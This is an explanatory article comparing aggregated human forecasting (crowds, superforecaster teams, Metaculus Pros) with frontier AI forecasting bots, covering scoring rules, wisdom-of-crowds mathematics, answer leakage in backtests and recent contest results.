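# Can aggregated human judgment check or outperform frontier AI?

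## What does it mean for a crowd to outperform or check an AI?

A collective judgment is a single answer formed from many people's answers. Juries, elections, committees and betting markets all produce collective judgments, which are often closer to the truth than most members' individual answers. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time and the systems built on them, now answers many of the same questions in minutes. Whether a crowd is still worth asking depends on whether one wants it to give a better answer than the AI, improve the AI's answer, or warn that the AI is wrong.

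An aggregate is a single judgment formed by pooling several. The simplest way to pool judgments is to average them, as when the organiser of a village fair takes the mean or median of visitors' guesses at a pumpkin's weight. A market pools judgments through prices. At a racecourse, the odds on a horse shorten as more money backs it. In a prediction market, people trade contracts on events, and if a contract that pays $1 if the event happens trades at 60 cents, the traders together put the chance at about 60%. A vote picks the option with the most support, as when a pub quiz team settles an answer by a show of hands. In deliberation, people share facts and arguments before their judgments are combined, as jurors do. People can also pool their judgment with a machine's. If a navigation app predicts arrival at 5:40 and passengers who know the local traffic guess 6:00, the driver may plan for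 5:50.

The AI models in this comparison are strong. By late 2026, frontier models were solving important open problems in mathematics. Partly for this reason, the forecaster de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, dropped his view of a year earlier that AI models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions (*Tetlock Among the Machines*). In the latest contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten paid human forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, but Wilson (2026) could not distinguish that lead from luck (*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

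### Keeping score

Most of these contests ask for probabilities, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. One dry day does not refute that forecast, but over many forecasts anyone can check whether the forecaster is calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. A useful forecaster is also sharp, moving towards 0% or 100% as far as the evidence allows. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

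The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards both. For one question it is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The forecaster's score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Suppose someone gives a candidate a 90% chance of winning, and the candidate wins: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. The same person gives a bill a 60% chance of passing, and it fails: 0.36. A strike gets 20% and never comes: 0.04. The average is 0.41 / 3, or about 0.137. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. (Brier's original version counts both outcomes and doubles all these figures, so scores from different studies may not be on the same scale.)

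Why square the error? Brier wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, recount. Take a forecaster who believes that rain has a 70% chance and wonders what number p to report. The penalty to expect is

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)².

The 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the weather, so no report can remove it. The rest of the expected penalty is zero only at p = 0.7, the honest answer. Reporting 100% would raise the expected penalty to 0.30. If the penalty were instead the plain distance between forecast and outcome, its expected value would be 0.7 − 0.4p. This falls as p rises, so the forecaster would do best by exaggerating to 100%. Statisticians call a rule strictly proper if only the honest report minimises the expected penalty.

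The score depends on how hard the questions are, since anyone can do well on whether the sun will rise, so a comparison is fair only when both sides answer the same questions. Honest forecasting gives the best expected score, but not necessarily the best chance of coming first. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a set of questions that all depend on one evenly matched election. A forecaster who bets everything on one winner will fail half the time, but will rank first far more often than a calibrated rival.

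### Accuracy, added value and detection

Saying that a crowd "beats" or "checks" an AI can mean any of three things. The first is that the crowd's answers are more accurate and should be used instead of the AI's. The second is that combining the crowd's answers with the AI's gives better answers than the AI alone. The third is that the crowd can identify which of the AI's answers are wrong. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) call the first kind of gain, from replacing one source with another, "replacement advantage" and the second, from adding a source to one already in use, "combination value".

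An invented example with five questions shows how the claims come apart.

| Question | AI | Crowd | Average of the two | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the central bank cut rates in March? | 90% | 70% | 80% | Yes |
| Will the port strike last past Friday? | 20% | 60% | 40% | No |
| Will the film open at number one? | 80% | 60% | 70% | Yes |
| Will the mayor resign this month? | 10% | 30% | 20% | No |
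| Will the two parties form a coalition by June? | 20% | 60% | 40% | Yes |
| **Brier score** | **0.148** | **0.172** | **0.138** | |

The crowd is less accurate than the AI, but the average of their forecasts is more accurate than either. Most of the AI's penalty comes from the coalition question, where the AI was confidently wrong and the crowd leaned the other way. Averaging reduces the AI's penalty by 0.28 on that question and increases it by 0.23 on the other four combined.

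Detecting an AI's errors is different from being more accurate than the AI. On both the strike and the coalition questions, the AI's forecast was 20% and the crowd's was 60%. The AI turned out to be right about the strike and wrong about the coalition, but the forecasts alone couldn't have shown this in advance. Disagreement with the crowd narrows the search for errors from five questions to two, which helps if somebody has time to look into both, but it doesn't show which of the two is the error. A crowd can also detect errors when it couldn't have produced an accurate answer itself, just as a diner who couldn't have cooked a dish can tell that it is burnt.

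A less accurate forecaster can still improve a combined forecast. Tiwari and colleagues found this with real data, though in their study the AI models were the less accurate side. They used 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best of their four language models alone had a Brier score about 25% worse than those forecasts after calibration, but a weighted mixture that included the models improved on the existing forecasts by about 3%. The models were openly available, had no web search and were well short of the frontier, so the result gives little idea of how much a crowd now adds to a frontier system.

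For people who supervise AI, detection matters most. Someone has to judge a model's answers, both to train it and to decide whether to rely on it. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), human supervision breaks down when the system works faster than a person can review or outside the reviewer's expertise. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to overcome these limits. The term goes back at least to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which used it for the problem of making limited human oversight sufficient. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may "outperform us on most skills relevant to the task".

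Researchers can study the problem early through sandwiching, a method based on a proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. They choose a task, such as giving medical advice, on which the model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and experts grade the result at the end. In a first, small trial on multiple-choice questions, people who could chat with an unreliable assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points. Other proposals change what the human has to judge. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposing answers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production.

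### The people and the bots

The word "superforecaster" comes from a research programme that ran between 2011 and 2015. The research arm of the US intelligence community paid five university groups to compete at predicting events such as naval clashes and moves in bond yields. One group, the Good Judgment Project, worked with volunteers and won every year. Each year it put its most accurate 2% together in teams and called them superforecasters. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023), some of whose authors took part in the project, reports that volunteers randomly assigned to teams beat those who worked alone in all four years.

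Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project, owns "superforecaster" as a trademark. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, its chief executive, Hatch, says that candidates for certification must answer at least 100 questions on its public site, and he objects when people use the name for the Pro forecasters whom Metaculus hires. Metaculus answered that every Pro has at least 176 resolved questions, that the median Pro has more than 900, and that all of them rank in the top 0.1% on its platform. Pros forecast for clients as well as in contests, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention received monthly forecasts of respiratory disease from them. Both groups are very good, but they are different people working under different rules, so a bot that matches one has not necessarily matched the other. It also matters whether the humans could confer. In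 *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment complains that the best-known comparison of AI with superforecasters relies on forecasts that individuals made in 2024, largely alone and with little updating. Good Judgment sells forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but the team experiments support it on this point.

A forecasting bot is usually a general model, such as Claude or GPT, inside a program that steers it through research. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a loop. The system starts with the question, the rules for settling it and whatever information is available that day. The model then chooses an action, such as running a search, opening a document, doing a calculation or handing part of the problem to another copy of itself. It adds the result to its working notes and chooses again, until it stops and gives a probability.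 Builders commonly run the whole loop several times, sometimes with different models, and take the mean or median of the answers, so a bot's forecast is often an aggregate too. Many builders then correct the result for habitual over- or underconfidence on earlier questions.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* compares forecasts from two bots and a human superforecaster on whether Americans will catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. A bot from the company FutureSearch took five minutes and $8 to produce a forecast of 7%, citing 212 sources. A rival bot gave 8.8%, and the superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the question. The forecasts are close, but nobody can score them until 2040.

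### Why the future makes a good test, and the past a poor one

Forecasting has become the main way to test crowds against AI because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made, so neither side can look them up or have memorised them. Researchers can later score the forecasts against what happened, without having to trust an expert panel's judgment. But a live test can take months or years, so researchers often use backtesting instead, in which they give a model a question from the past, tell it to ignore everything after a certain date, and score its answer immediately.

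Answers can leak into such tests in several ways. Sometimes a model can deduce the answer from the fact that the question has already been resolved. Paleka and colleagues imagine a 2025 test that includes a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She would have reached 100 in 2026, so if the question already has an answer, it must be no. Search engines can also reveal answers. When Paleka and colleagues limited a search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo to January to September 2024, the results included a page dated January that highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, announced in October. The training cutoff, the date after which a model supposedly has no information, is only a rough guide, because developers may add later material. Old questions also tend to come from platforms where people had already posted their own probabilities. A model that matches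 the crowd on those questions may be repeating its forecasts, and a bot that can look up today's market price can do the same on a live question.

A small leak of information about the outcome is enough to spoil a result. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models leaked information as a shift in the forecast towards the true outcome. If an event happened and the forecast without the leak would have been 40%, the penalty would be 0.36. A half-remembered news story that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, cuts the penalty to 0.09. Because the score squares the error, halving the error removes three quarters of the penalty.

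Comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff is the usual check for leaked answers in a backtest, but it does not work. Zhang and Stadie ran a version of it on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so no answer could have leaked. Four of the five still looked contaminated, because models legitimately know more about events close to their cutoff, which produces the same pattern as leakage. Zhang and Stadie do not reject backtests. They show that leakage can be estimated using an outside reference, such as a second model that cannot have seen the outcomes. At the cutoffs they could test, they found no significant leakage in five models whose raw scores had looked suspicious. Live questions avoid memorised outcomes altogether, but the results may arrive after newer models have replaced the ones tested.

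## Why can a crowd judge better than its members?

In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton published an analysis of a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth. Visitors had paid sixpence each to guess how much a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. Galton borrowed the entry cards, discarded 13 defective or illegible ones, and ranked the other 787 guesses. The middle guess was 1,208 lb and the ox weighed 1,197 lb. Wallis checked the worksheets for *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (2014) and found that Galton had printed both figures slightly wrong. The mean guess was 1,197 lb, exactly the ox's weight, although about half the entrants missed by 35 lb or more.

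An exact hit takes some luck, and the entrants included butchers and farmers who knew cattle. Most crowds do less well. In *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022) examined 15,455 contests, in each of which about 35 professional economists predicted a US economic indicator. The crowd's average error was about 20%, compared with 22% for an economist picked at random and 31% for a standard statistical model. The winner of each contest missed by 15% on average, but nobody could have known in advance who would win. The crowd's mean beat every participant in only 1.5% of the contests. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari suspect that crowds owe their reputation to people retelling the ox story and forgetting the failures.

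### Voting

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet showed when a majority vote is more accurate than a single judge. Suppose three judges each have a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, so one judge's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. Adding more judges raises this further, but only if each is right more than half the time. If each is right less than half the time, the majority is less accurate than a single judge, and adding judges makes it worse.

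| Number of judges | Majority right, if each judge is right 60% of the time | If each is right 40% of the time | If each is right 70% of the time on three questions in four and 30% on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% | 64.2% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% | 71.1% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 2.1% | 75.0% |

The last column shows what happens without independence. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but it doesn't make their errors independent, because they have often read the same reports or heard the same witness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls these shared influences common causes. In the example, the evidence is misleading on one question in four. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall, but a large crowd is almost always right when the evidence is good and almost always wrong when it misleads, so its accuracy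 never passes 75%. The two cases can't be told apart by the size of the majority, since the vote splits about 70 to 30 in both.

### Averaging

For numerical guesses, the benefit of pooling follows from an identity, often called the diversity prediction theorem:

(crowd's error)² = average of the individual squared errors − diversity

The crowd's guess here is the mean, and diversity is the average squared distance of the guesses from that mean. Suppose three people guess 80, 110 and 125 when the true value is 100. Their mean is 105, so the crowd's squared error is 25. The individual squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. The squared distances from the mean are 625, 25 and 400, so the diversity is 350. Subtracting the diversity from the average individual squared error gives the crowd's squared error, 375 − 350 = 25.

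This always works because each person's error can be split into the distance from the guess to the mean and the distance from the mean to the truth. Squaring the sum and averaging over everybody cancels the cross terms, because signed distances from a mean add up to zero. That leaves the diversity plus the crowd's squared error. Diversity can't be negative, so the crowd's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error. The Brier score is also a squared error, so the identity holds for probability forecasts too. In the five-question example earlier, the AI's and the crowd's scores average 0.160, and subtracting their diversity of 0.022 gives the averaged forecast's score of 0.138.

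A crowd benefits when its members are wrong in different directions, but it can become more diverse and less accurate at the same time. If the highest guess changes from 125 to 155, diversity rises from 350 to 950, and the crowd's squared error rises from 25 to 225, because the new guess adds more individual error than diversity. *Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020) found the same pattern in professional economic forecasts, where wider disagreement went with larger crowd errors.

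### The cost of shared errors

A short calculation shows how much overlap in people's errors costs. Suppose that n judges have errors that average zero over many questions, each with variance σ² (the average squared error), and that any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they move in lockstep. The variance of the sum of the errors is n individual variances plus n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

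[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As the crowd grows, the second term in the bracket shrinks towards zero, but the first stays the same. With 1,000 judges and ρ = 0.3, the bracket is 0.3007. About 3.3 independent judges (1/0.3007) would give the same variance.

| Judges in the crowd | Worth in independent judges, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
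| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analysed this problem for forecasters and other sources of estimates. Correlated errors are the main limit on crowds, and recruiting more people of the same kind barely helps. If judges' errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, adding a second thousand judges to the first would help less than adding 0.01 of an independent judge. One equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs would add the equivalent of a whole independent judge, if the outsider's answer gets about 23% of the weight. Whether people can improve an AI's forecast therefore depends on both their accuracy and how far their errors overlap with the AI's.

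The formula assumes that errors average zero, and often they don't. If everybody tends to guess 10 units too low, that bias adds 100 to the crowd's expected squared error no matter how many people take part.

Some direct evidence suggests that overlap matters in practice. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) cites a comparison of human groups in which those with less correlated probability judgments were more accurate, even after allowing for how good their members were individually. He found a similar benefit when pooling the forecasts of 15 language models.

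### Better ways to pool

A few extreme guesses can distort the mean. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate figures such as Switzerland's population density, which was 184 people per square kilometre. The mean of their first guesses was 2,644, because a few people guessed far too high, while the median was 130. Galton preferred the median because a majority of voters would reject any other guess as too high or too low. The median is also always at least as close to the truth as half the crowd, which the mean is not guaranteed to be. If the truth lies above the median, everyone who guessed below the median is further from the truth than the median is, and the same holds the other way round. In the economists' contests, the mean beat a majority of participants only 67% of the time, though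 the mean and median had nearly the same average error.

To combine probabilities, many statisticians prefer to average log-odds. A probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so 90% is 9 to 1, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Forecasts of 50%, 90% and 99% have a plain mean of about 80%. Their odds are 1, 9 and 99, and averaging the logarithms gives odds of about 9.6, or 91%. On this scale the step from 99% to 99.9% is large, as it should be if the forecaster has good reason to be that sure. But an overconfident forecaster can then shift the crowd's answer a lot, and a single forecast of 100% would fix it at 100%. Douven notes that the case for log-odds assumes well-calibrated forecasters with independent judgments. His language models did not meet these conditions well, and a plain mean of their forecasts scored better.

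Even a good average can be too close to 50%. Imagine three analysts who start at 50% on whether a minister will resign. Each finds an independent piece of evidence and moves to 70%, so any average of their forecasts is 70%. Someone who had seen all three pieces would multiply the three odds of 7 to 3 together and reach 93%. If all three analysts had read the same article, 70% would be right. Forecasters correct for this by "extremizing", which means pushing the average away from 50%, usually by multiplying its log-odds by some number a. In this example, a should be 3 if the evidence is entirely separate and 1 if it is entirely shared. Real crowds fall in between, so forecasters have to estimate a from past questions. Extremizing too much makes wrong forecasts score worse. If the minister stays, the Brier penalty is 0.49 for a forecast of 70% and 0.86 for one of 93%.

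Another refinement gives people with better records more weight. With equal votes, a group can be less accurate than its best member. If one judge is right 80% of the time and two others 60%, all independently, their majority is right only 74% of the time. But the weaker judges still carry information. If three 60% judges all disagree with the 80% judge, the 80% judge is still slightly more likely to be right. If a fourth joins them, the four are slightly more likely to be right. The same arithmetic applies if the 80% judge is an AI model, though if the people share a misconception, it would take more than four of them to outweigh the model. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that the Good Judgment Project's best algorithm weighted forecasters differently, discounted older forecasts and then extremized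 the result.

Weighting people's answers requires a track record, which a crowd may not have. In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed the "surprisingly popular" rule, which needs no track record and can select a minority's answer. The organiser asks each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Perhaps 60% say yes, because it is the city they have heard of, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. The 40% who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect most people to get it wrong. If people predict, on average, that 25% will say no, and 40% do, "no" wins. The rule works only if some people know the answer and realise that others don't.

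### Seeing other people's answers

So far each person has answered alone. Lorenz and colleagues tested what happens when people can see one another's guesses. They put students into groups of 12 and didn't let them talk. Each student answered six factual questions five times each and was paid for getting close to the truth. Between rounds, the students saw nothing of the others' guesses on two questions, the group's mean on another two, and everyone's guesses from all earlier rounds on the last two.

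When students could see one another's answers, their guesses converged, but the crowd's error did not fall significantly. Lorenz and colleagues measured error on a logarithmic scale because the guesses were so skewed. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, so an outsider looking at the middle guesses would have been more likely to miss it. The students still grew more confident. Anyone consulting such a group would find more agreement and confidence without a significant gain in accuracy.

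The identity for squared errors implies that if diversity falls while the crowd's error stays the same, the average member's error must have fallen. Seeing other people's guesses therefore made the students' own guesses more accurate on average, but it didn't improve the crowd's estimate.

Later work questioned whether social influence has one typical effect. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduced the Zurich results with a mathematical model in which opinions wander at random and also pull on one another, and concluded that the benefit depends on how diverse and how accurate the group is at the start. The guesses of 80, 110 and 125 illustrate this. If the person who said 125 moves halfway to the mean of 105 and the others stay put, the new mean is about 102, closer to the true value of 100. If the person who said 80 moves halfway instead, the new mean is about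 109. Sharing guesses helps the crowd when the people who move are those whose errors were pulling the average away from the truth. The Zurich groups got a little accidental help because their typical guesses were too low and the mean on the screen was usually far too high, so moving toward it raised their guesses.

### Training, teams and selection

The students in Zurich could exchange numbers but not reasons. Mellers and colleagues tested fuller exchange on real events, in experiments for the Good Judgment Project inside the forecasting tournament. In the first year, 2011–12, they randomly assigned about 1,600 volunteers to different conditions. Some took a 45-minute course in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. Others took a course in imagining scenarios, or no course. Within each group, some people worked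 alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of others' forecasts, and some joined online teams of up to 25. In the second year, the researchers kept the most effective conditions and added the superforecaster teams. The scores below are from the second year and are half the published figures, to match the Brier scale used here.

| Condition, 2012–13 | Forecasts in a question's first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
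|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, probability training | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle weeks, training alone cut the penalty by about 8%, working in a team by 18%, and both together by 28%. The training took less than an hour, so it is impressive that its effect lasted all season.

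These are averages of individual scores, so some of the teams' gain could come from members moving towards the group's view without that view improving, as happened in Zurich. The first-year volunteers who could see others' forecasts but not talk to anyone provide a rough check. Among people with probability training, those working alone scored 0.180 in the middle weeks, those who saw the spread of forecasts 0.170, and team members 0.150. Copying the crowd can explain the improvement from 0.180 to 0.170 more easily than the one from 0.170 to 0.150, especially as the website did not systematically show team members one another's forecasts. Team members who posted more comments were also somewhat more accurate. But teams received extra coaching in how to work together, which may account for part of their lead.

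Teams could also be wrong together. One question asked whether government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such clashes had happened, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without one. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on the question, worse than the 0.66 scored by untrained people working alone.

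Selection had the largest effect. For the second year, Mellers and colleagues took 60 of the best performers from the first and placed them in five teams of 12. These teams pulled further ahead, although their scores should have slipped back towards the average if their earlier success had been luck. Their penalty in the middle weeks was about a third lower than that of ordinary trained teams. In *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, Mellers and colleagues (2015) report that top performers avoided the expected decline two years in a row. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which followed 743 participants over the same two years, also found that individual skill was surprisingly stable. Better forecasters tended to score higher on cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness.

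The effect of the elite teams themselves is less clear, because no comparable group of top performers worked alone. The superforecasters also worked much harder. They averaged 7.8 forecasts per question, revising as news came in, while members of ordinary teams averaged 1.6.

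## Do the best human forecasters still beat AI?

Until mid-2025 the best human forecasters clearly beat AI. In the second quarter of that year, a team of ten Pros, the experienced forecasters whom Metaculus pays, beat a team of the ten best bots. Metaculus calculated that if the teams had been equally good, luck would have produced a lead that large about once in 100,000 contests. In 2026 the humans' lead almost disappeared, and it is now unclear which side is ahead.

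Most of the evidence comes from two live contests. In FutureEval, Metaculus gives Pros and bots the same questions at the same time. ForecastBench compares current AI systems with superforecasters who answered a different set of questions in 2024.

### Early claims of victory

Some developers said AI had beaten human forecasters well before the live contests were close. In September 2024, Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety reported that their bot had outperformed the Metaculus crowd on 177 past questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952. They had corrected the bot's forecasts for habitual over- or underconfidence, but not the crowd's. Without that correction, the bot scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd.

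Because the questions were old, the answers could also have leaked to the bot. Its total lead across the 177 questions was about 0.32 (177 × 0.0018). If a leak raised its forecast for one event that did happen from 40% to 80%, the penalty on that question would fall from 0.36 to 0.04, enough to account for the entire lead. When the researcher Danny Halawi tried other questions, the advantage did not reappear.

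A year later, the investment firm Bridgewater made a stronger case for its AIA Forecaster. On two past rounds of ForecastBench, it scored 0.108, slightly better than the median superforecast's 0.111. Its builders found leaks in 1.65% of search results. They also tested it on 64 live questions, but against market prices rather than superforecasters, and there were too few questions to show whether the forecaster or the market was more accurate.

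### Pros against bots

FutureEval avoids these problems by using live questions. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring season, which ran from January to April. That season, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter. The Pros answered 99 of these, which Metaculus picked largely at random. They had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and could not see what the Pros had said. Metaculus then pooled each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

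Of 173 bots, the ten that score best on any set of questions will include some that were lucky. Metaculus therefore chose the bot team by its results on questions the Pros did not answer, and compared the teams only on questions the Pros did answer, so that luck in the selection would not inflate the bot team's score.

The head-to-head score for a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(b / p),

where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the outcome that occurred. If the bots say 70% and the Pros 80%, and the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7/0.8), or about −13. If it doesn't happen, they score 100 × ln(0.3/0.2), or about +41. A negative average means that the Pros did better.

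| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | What the bots' forecast amounts to where the Pros gave the right outcome 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 62.5% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 64.0% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 58.6% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 69.1% |
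| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 69.8% |

The 95% interval is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The summer interval is calculated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two sides were equal.

The interval for spring 2026 lies entirely above the one for April to June 2025, so luck is a poor explanation for the bots' improvement. It is harder to say when they caught up, because the series has no result for the second half of 2025. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but its wider interval allows for a larger gap in either direction. Chance could easily produce a change as large as the one between the two seasons (p = 0.784).

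The Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the spring questions but led by only 1.25 points. A forecaster can win most questions without being more accurate overall. Suppose the Pros give each of many unlikely events a 5% chance and the bots give each 10%. When an event doesn't happen, the Pros outscore the bots by about 5 points. When one does, the bots outscore the Pros by 69. If 7% of the events happen, the Pros win 93% of the questions, but the total scores are about even. Something like this seems to have happened in the spring, when many of the bots' wins were by larger margins than the Pros' wins.

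People also did better in the individual rankings. In spring, Pros took nine of the top ten places and the best bot came tenth. In summer, they took the top four places and six of the top ten. Most Pros beat every bot, yet the bots' team nearly tied with the Pros' team. One likely reason is that the Pros could see one another's forecasts. As in the Zurich experiment, that makes individuals more accurate but leaves less to gain from pooling their forecasts. The bots worked separately, so pooling could cancel more of their errors. Against the Pro team in spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

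The ranking also adds up points instead of averaging them, which penalises bots that miss questions. In spring, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.16 points per question, the fifth-best average among the leaders, but it finished fifteenth because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous, because ranking more individuals makes it more likely that some will be misplaced by luck.

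The human forecasters may have had help from AI too. According to de Neufville, top forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their own analysis. The Pros' results are therefore weak evidence of how well people would now do without it.

### Too close to call

A FutureEval season has too few questions to detect a small difference between the Pros and the bots, so failing to find one doesn't show that they are equally good. The spring interval implies that the score had a standard deviation of about 18 points across questions. If the Pros were better by 1.25 points, Metaculus would need about 1,700 shared questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. At 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, that would take more than five years, and the bots would have changed many times by then.

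Showing that two forecasters are equal for practical purposes takes a different test, which sets the largest difference that wouldn't matter and checks whether the whole interval falls within that margin. With a margin of 5 points either way, anything from about 67% to 74% is close enough when the Pros say 70%. The spring interval fits within that margin, but the summer one doesn't. Neither fits within a margin of 2 points. Someone who wants a rough forecast of next month's petrol price can reasonably treat the two teams as interchangeable, but someone who bets on thousands of questions can't, because a small edge adds up.

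The gap could also stay small because both sides are near the limit of what anyone can predict. Astral Codex Ten quotes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, researchers sceptical of claims about superhuman AI, who expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at predicting geopolitical events such as elections, because chance plays too large a part in them. The results so far fit that view, but they also fit the view that AI is improving steadily and happens to be passing the human level now. If bots open a clear lead over the next year or two, Kapoor and Narayanan will have been wrong.

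### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup ranks people and bots together on about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, people came first and second, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In July, Metaculus users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. By 20 August, a bot called laertes was leading and bots held five of the top ten places, though the tournament was still running. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. The autumn Cup opened on 28 August and runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

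Luck greatly affects results over fifty questions. As a rough guide, FutureEval's top Pro in spring averaged 25.3 points over 99 questions, with a margin of error of about ±6.4 points. Over fifty questions, the margin would grow to about ±9. Fewer than 5 points separated that Pro from the tenth-place bot, so a rerun with new questions could easily reorder the whole top ten.

The Cup's standings changed about as much as this suggests. When Astral Codex Ten compared the spring top ten with the interim summer table, only two people and two bots were in the top ten both times. Preseen's bot had dropped to fortieth. Finishing in the top ten shows that a forecaster is good, but we can learn little from one season's winner about whether people or bots are better.

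### ForecastBench and the superforecasters of 2024

ForecastBench has many more AI entrants than human ones, and its human forecasts are old. It uses two kinds of yes-or-no question, dataset questions and market questions, which count equally towards the overall score. A computer program generates the dataset questions from templates and public records, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, come from four forecasting sites: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

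The superforecasters answered one set of questions in mid-2024. The newest AI systems have answered an entirely different set, so the organisers have to adjust the scores for difficulty. Roughly, this requires a point of comparison that covers both sets, such as an older model that answered both. Suppose the superforecasters scored 0.08 on the old questions and a new bot scores 0.10 on the new ones, where lower is better. If an older model scored 0.12 on the old set and 0.14 on the new set, the new questions look harder by 0.02, and the superforecasters and the bot are tied after adjustment. But the older model may have done worse only because its knowledge was out of date. In that case, the new questions were no harder, and the adjustment makes the bot look better than it is.

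In January 2026, superforecasters still led the best AI by 0.017 Brier points, according to *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds. The leading AI score was 0.102, having improved by 0.015 over the previous year, so the gap was equal to about a year of progress. The paper projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

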